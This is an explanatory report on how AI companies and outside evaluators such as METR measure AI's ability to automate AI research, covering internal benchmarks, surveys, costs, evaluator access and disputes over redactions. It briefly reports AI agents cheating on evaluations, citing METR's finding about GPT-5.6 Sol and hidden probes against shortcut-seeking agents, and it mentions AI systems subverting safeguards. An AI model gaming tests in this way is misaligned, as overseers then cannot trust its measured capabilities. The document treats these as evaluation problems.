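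A grader also has to withstand agents that look for shortcuts, so InfraDev includes hidden probes. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it reported that METR had detected too much cheating on its software tasks to consider the model's resulting time horizon reliable.

### OpenAI's internal tests

OpenAI's early test of this kind, OpenAI PRs, resembled SWE-bench but used pull requests from the company's own code. OpenAI-Proof Q&A used 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day, and some had affected large training runs. The agent could read the code and the records of the run, and had to explain what had gone wrong.

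In August 2025, GPT-5 solved about 45% of the pull requests but only about 2% of the past bottlenecks. This suggested that agents could write many of OpenAI's code changes but could rarely find the cause of a serious delay. The company still included both tests in its December 2025 system card (a safety report published with a model) for GPT-5.2-Codex.

By summer 2026 neither kind of test was very informative. OpenAI said that Monorepo-Bench, a later test based on internal code changes, was close to saturation. It also reviewed OpenAI-Proof Q&A and found that some problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. The low scores therefore understated agents' skill at diagnosis, though OpenAI did not say how many problems were affected.

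OpenAI's replacement for these tests uses 41 real bugs from internal research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The company chose debugging because bugs waste compute and delay experiments. It also expects agents to improve at debugging early, since many of the tasks require searching through a lot of information but not building new infrastructure. The test also includes six tasks in which the agent must rediscover bad behaviour by a model, or a faulty training environment, without being told what to look for.

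OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra, which equals 32 of 41 bugs. With so few bugs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 88%. The result is still strong evidence that agents can now find many bugs in a private research codebase, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would notice a problem that nobody had reported.

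The score was still below the level OpenAI associates with "High" capability in AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines High as roughly equivalent to giving each of its researchers a skilled mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached that threshold in November, the first publicly released OpenAI model to do so.

The rest of the suite is less closely tied to past work. In KernelGen 1P, agents write fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware, which is a realistic test of working with an unfamiliar chip. The other three resemble the benchmarks that outsiders use:

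- NanoGPT gives the agent one H100 and asks it to train a small language model faster. The score is the share of the original training time that the agent saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it is about 3.6 times as fast as the starting code.
- PostTrainBench Lite gives the agent one H100 and five hours to improve a small pretrained model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 models often fell back on a narrow set of strategies.
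- MLE-Bench Revised has 72 machine learning competition problems. It ranks each solution against a collection of strong ones.

OpenAI cautions that success on NanoGPT does not show that a model could "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs". None of the five tests would show that directly.

### Anthropic's move to surveys and usage data

Anthropic's internal research suites consisted mostly of self-contained tasks, such as speeding up kernels, training a simulated four-legged robot and making a small language model train faster on ordinary processors. Anthropic considered a fourfold speedup on the language-model task equivalent to four to eight hours of skilled human work. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved about a 16-fold speedup in late 2025.

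In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research, so the tests could no longer help rule out that the model could do a junior researcher's work. Anthropic therefore relied more on the judgement of its staff. It surveyed 16 employees, and none thought that better supporting software could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

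A survey can cover the parts of a job that are hard to turn into a test, because employees see how the model handles vague requests and long projects. But 16 people is a small sample. Even if 17% of all similar employees disagreed, a random sample of that size would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. People can also misjudge their own experience, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did when they thought AI had saved them time.

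Usage data depend less on impressions. Anthropic's later estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development, for example, drew on a month of work records. These data show what agents do in practice, but not what a new model could do if given the same work. A test built from past work can measure this, because the evaluator can give each new model the same problems.

### Deleting a paper's contribution

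The nearest public equivalent of these tests uses published research instead of a company's private records. Mang, Zheng and colleagues built *FrontierCS 2* (October 2026) from code that researchers had released with their papers. They deleted the part that implemented each paper's main contribution and asked agents to write something better. The 48 tasks, all but one made this way, cover 13 areas of computer science, from machine learning systems to databases and robotics.

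One task comes from a method for generating video faster. It groups similar pieces of the video together, calculates the most important comparisons between groups and estimates the rest. Mang and colleagues removed the routines that do this but left the code that calls them. To pass, the agent's version must run in at most 96% of the original code's time, with almost no loss of image quality.

The agent has five hours and no internet access. It can submit a patch at any time, and a separate program returns a score on a set of development examples. The agent never sees the scoring code, the authors' solution or the final examples. At the end it must choose one of its patches, and it passes only if that patch meets the standard on every measure and every final example.

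Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the tasks, and each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half. All 12 agents failed the same 16 tasks, a third of the benchmark. Most solutions that beat the authors' code on the combined score still failed because they fell short on at least one measure or example. This standard is demanding but realistic, since a company would not want a faster training method that sometimes gave bad results.

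Some of the 16 unsolved tasks may be impossible, however. The video task requires code 4% faster than the authors' own, so their code doesn't pass. The usual check with the original solution therefore shows that the task runs, but not that anyone can pass it. Each agent also had only one attempt per task, and two of the failures occurred because the provider of Gemini 4 Argon refused to run the task.

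### Giving agents a budget

FrontierML, published in November, tests whether agents can spend money well. Its 21 tasks cover areas such as language-model training, vision and computer use, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 481*. Their designers modelled them on work at AI companies and universities. The agent gets a computer without AI chips for 12 hours, a few examples to check its work, and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and compute. It must deliver a working model, which the evaluators run on an H100 without internet access and test on hidden data that differ from the examples.

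The results are average gains in score across the 21 tasks:

| | With $10 | With $200 | Benefit of the extra $190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | 66.1 | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 58.8 | 13.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | 29.6 | 4.1 |

Opus 5.5's score improved more with the extra money than the human researcher's did, although it started lower and had more room to improve. With $200, it scored slightly higher than the human did with $10. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, improved much less.

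Choosing how to spend a limited budget is an important part of research that most benchmarks leave out. The sums are tiny by frontier standards, though. At $2 per chip-hour, $200 pays for 100 hours on one H100, or about one and a half full RE-Bench attempts. At the same price, running a cluster of 32,000 chips costs $200 about every 11 seconds.

### Running every task three times

The AutoLab study, *Beyond Final Scores*, shows how misleading a single attempt can be. It ran seven models three times on each of 36 tasks, for a total of 756 runs, with time limits of two to 12 hours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores of the best and worst models differed by 0.237. The difference fell to 0.122 when only each model's best of three attempts counted, because the weaker models could often find a good solution, but not reliably.

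Two models with similar scores can also have different weaknesses. GPT-5.5 was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at producing working code, while Gemini was better at keeping its gains and recovering from changes that made things worse. On model-development tasks, agents nearly always produced code that ran but were worse at keeping their gains than on any other kind of task.

Only three of the 252 best solutions (one per model and task) counted as new methods. The others mainly adapted or combined known techniques. Much human engineering also works this way, as the nanoGPT speedrun shows, so the result is weak evidence that agents lag behind people. The models also date from July or earlier.

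In most tests, each agent starts with no memory of earlier tasks, whereas an employee remembers earlier projects. Such experience can help or mislead an agent. When agents in the study could use experience from other tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average rose by 0.093, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Realism | Repeatability | Risk of leaked answers | Cost | Grading |
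|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code changes | Real changes to private code | High | Low if training excludes them | Staff time to write briefs and tests | Hidden tests |
| OpenAI's past bugs | Real research failures | Depends on the saved records | Low if training excludes them | Staff time to rebuild each case | Whether the agent finds and resolves the bug |
| FrontierCS 2 | Real research code, but public | High | Papers may be in training data | Five hours per run, some with a GPU | Comparison with the authors' code |
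| FrontierML | Modelled on real work, with real spending | Lower, since prices and available data change | Hidden test data | Up to $200 per task, plus the agent's own use | Hidden test data |
| AutoLab | Expert-written tasks | High, but results vary between runs | Known techniques can score well | About $4 to $90 per run for the agent | Automatic score |

Keeping test items private is the best protection against leaks. InnovationEval lost much of its value for testing newer models because their training data probably included the paper it was based on. Cutting off internet access, as FrontierCS 2 does, doesn't remove what a model has already memorized.

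Realism and repeatability are hard to combine in one test. OpenAI-Proof Q&A came closest to the problems of large runs, but it was also the test with impossible items. These may be related, because a large run depends on hardware and measurements that an evaluator can't fully restore.

### Problems that somebody had already solved

A common objection to all these tests is that items drawn from past work favour problems someone already knew how to solve. Suppose a company has 100 technical problems in a year. Its engineers solve 40 and keep good records, solve another 30 without usable records, and never solve the last 30. An agent that can solve 80% of the first group, 50% of the second and 10% of the third will score 80% on a test built from the first group but solve only half of the company's problems.

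Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers and selected five for their test. Among other exclusions, they removed papers without public code or data and those that needed a GPU with more than 24 GB of memory. These requirements are sensible for a cheap and fair test, but they exclude the work that most resembles frontier AI development.

One reply is that a known solution need not limit what an agent can find. One FrontierCS 2 task concerns private information retrieval, which lets someone read a database entry without the server learning which one. In the authors' solution, every reply includes many values that the reader rarely needs, because asking for only the useful one would reveal an earlier request. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced these values with two checksums that let the reader work out the missing value. This shortened the messages far more than any other passing solution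 did.

The grader gave the idea little credit. GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a much smaller saving, and Mang and colleagues found the idea only by reading the patches. A test can therefore allow new ideas without rewarding them.

Solved problems also make up much of a company's daily work, so they are a reasonable guide to how much routine engineering agents could take over, but a poor one to whether agents could solve problems that the staff could not. To test that, a company could save the code and measurements on the day a problem appears, before anyone knows the answer, and include every such problem in the test. Some unsolved problems would be impossible to grade, but for the slow training job, the grader would only need to check the speed and confirm that no text was missing.

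## Who can run realistic tests: cost, access and secrecy

A frontier company that wants to turn a slow training job on 512 chips into a test already has the code, measurements and chips. A third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the company's models or examines its research process, has none of these. It could rent chips from a cloud provider, but the provider couldn't supply the company's code or records.

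### The price of 64 nodes

At $2 per chip-hour, the price in the earlier examples, one eight-chip node for a day costs

$$8 \text{ chips} \times 24 \text{ hours} \times 2 \text{ dollars} = 384 \text{ dollars}$$

The 512 chips make up 64 nodes, which for a week cost

$$512 \text{ chips} \times 168 \text{ hours} \times 2 \text{ dollars} \approx 172{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

A useful test has to compare several models and run each of them more than once:

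| | One node for a day | 64 nodes for a week |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $384 | $172,000 |
| Five models, three attempts each | $5,760 | $2.6 million |
| The same on 20 different tasks | $115,000 | $52 million |
| One model, 100 attempts at one task | $38,400 | $17 million |

With a hundred attempts, an evaluator could measure a success rate near 50% to within about ten percentage points. If chips cost $4 an hour, every cost figure would double. The evaluator would also have to pay for the agents' tokens, for engineers to build the tasks, and for people to attempt the same tasks for comparison.

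A week-long attempt on 64 nodes costs about 17 times the budget METR gave each model in its speedrun study, and over 4,000 times as much as an InfraDev attempt, which needs one node for 2.5 hours. Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free tokens.

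Some realistic tests need less than a week. An agent might find a stalled worker in two hours, and 64 nodes for two hours cost about $2,000. Fifteen attempts would cost about $31,000, if a provider would rent out that many connected nodes for such a short time. Tests are expensive when the agent has to train a model and see how it turns out.

A frontier company could easily afford even the week-long attempts. All 15 would use about 40 hours of a 32,000-chip cluster, and their $2.6 million cost is about 0.03% of what Epoch AI projected OpenAI would spend on R&D compute in 2025.

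### What evaluators cannot rent

An evaluator could install public training software on a rented cluster, break something and ask an agent to repair it. But the agent may know that software from its training data, whereas a company's private code has conventions that nobody outside has seen. The evaluator would also have to guess which faults are common, because companies publish few records of their failures. And a rented cluster has no other teams changing the code or competing for the chips.

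Outsiders also lack access to the newest models. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump in capability with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the pace of progress. Results from unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look much more likely.

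Evaluators get some early access. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities without harder tasks. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices on a more open-ended research task.

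By September, METR depended more on what Anthropic told it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and supplemented these with its own tests over ten business days. It had the same ten days with Claude Opus 5.5, and METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. In November, METR's summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) referred readers to a separate assessment based on far more internal information.

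### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

That assessment is the fullest public example of outside access to a frontier company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also provided metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

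METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that combines many benchmarks. It compared how fast scores rose in two periods:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points per year since October 2025}}{\text{points per year from March 2024 to October 2025}}$$

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year now brings almost as much progress as two years did before.

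Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. With other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggests the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

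An unusually slow earlier period would also inflate the result. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 afterwards. The ratio would be 1.9, but if Anthropic's normal pace had been 13 points a year, the true acceleration would be about 1.5.

METR also considered evidence other than benchmarks. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the gap between 12 and two shows that people's sense of their own speed is a poor guide to the pace of a whole company.

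Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. No benchmark research task provides this kind of evidence about the output of frontier AI development. But METR had to measure that output with benchmarks, which are increasingly saturated. It also didn't give agents any of the company's work under controlled conditions, so the assessment can't show how well a particular agent would run a large training job or choose what to scale.

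### What METR could not examine or publish

METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. Lorica adds that METR's access to internal systems was limited and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

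Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but readers can't check its reasoning there. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so some readers might have disagreed with its conclusions even if they had seen that evidence.

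METR also disclosed two pressures on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### The review of Anthropic's risk report

On the same day, METR published a second document about the section on risks from automated research in Anthropic's August safety report. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated these risks as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated.

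METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, concluding from the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy that Anthropic had apparently passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

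Only people with access to the private version of the August report could know how close Anthropic's estimate of its speedup from AI was to a factor of two. In public, Anthropic described a considerable speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Brinsa reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", though both descriptions are accurate.

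An earlier review showed the value of checking a company's evidence. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case also relied substantially on non-public material such as its internal research tests.

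### The argument over secrecy

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety-related information could help malicious actors.

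The redactions have a justification beyond commercial interest. If the redacted evidence showed which stage of training gained most from AI help, and how, a rival could copy the method within weeks. Anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast should not want that. The case for withholding results is weaker, because knowing that Anthropic's research had become 1.97 times as fast would teach a rival little about how to speed up its own.

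In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues for openness, giving her own views rather than METR's. Companies find it hard to share detailed information privately, for social and legal reasons, so they learn about each other's safety practices mainly from what the others publish. Published evidence would also let scientists outside the industry help set safety standards and judge whether an evaluator had done a good job. Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary. She and her colleagues published the methods they used in METR's investigation of a security incident at Hugging Face, but not their prompts or code.

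The arguments for and against publishing detailed reports rest partly on the same point. If companies learn mostly from each other's publications, a detailed report can spread both good safety practice and faster research methods. An evaluator could partly separate these effects by publishing rates, sample sizes and the strongest evidence against its own conclusion, while leaving out the techniques. This would be difficult for bottlenecks, because rivals could use a description of what slows a company down to decide what to fix in their own work.

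### Four ways to get better evidence

| Approach | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Private records and conversations with staff | Evidence that the public can check |
| Company-run tests with an outside audit | Private code, new models and large clusters | Independence, unless the auditor controls the choice of tasks |
| Public compute for evaluators | Large tests that others can repeat | Private code, failure records and unreleased models |
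| Required reporting | Comparable figures from every company over time | What a new model could do on a given task |

Anthropic has begun to try the first approach. In October it gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). Anthropic's redaction rights are narrower here than in the November assessment, where it could redact anything non-public, but they might still cover much of what matters about large training runs.

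Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank examiners have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the industry, since METR itself says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to distrust its findings, given that METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the August threshold and the evidence in the February report.

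Company-run tests would come closest to measuring agents on real frontier work. An auditor could choose 20 incidents, solved or unsolved, at random from the company's records and set the grading rules in advance. The company would recreate the conditions of each incident and run the agents on its own cluster. The auditor would then read the transcripts and check that the company had reported every attempt. The company would keep its code private and could publish the success rates without describing the incidents. Nobody has yet published a test of this kind.

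Public compute would be most useful for tests that other researchers can repeat. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access. At $2 per chip-hour, a government could rent 512 chips for a year for about $9 million, enough for 52 week-long attempts or thousands of two-hour ones. Even without private code, evaluators could use the chips to test whether agents that do well on one node also do well on 64.

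Reporting would show how far automation has gone in practice. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for this in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and suggest who should collect each one. They expect companies to find it relatively easy to track researcher headcount, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. Recording how researchers spend their time would take more work, and checking past work for errors that human reviewers had missed would take the most.

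Because some figures are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Good candidates for such reporting include the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and cases of AI systems subverting their instructions or safeguards. Data on compute could also cover some of what METR could not check at Anthropic. No metric is reliable alone, because a falling headcount, for instance, might reflect automation or just a shortage of money. Without a legal duty to report, companies could publish only the flattering figures.

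The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress use its existing subpoena power to get the unredacted version of METR's report from Anthropic. Mowshowitz endorses the proposal, though he accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all.

### The White House accord

By mid-October 2026, Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

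As Anthropic describes it, the pledge does not specifically require an auditor to examine research automation. An audit of a company's own safety policy could still cover it, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. But an auditor who only confirmed that a company had followed its procedures would not need to test an agent on a cluster, or even ask what share of the company's research its agents now do. Whether the pledge produces any evidence on those questions will depend on what each company asks its auditor to examine and how much access it gives.
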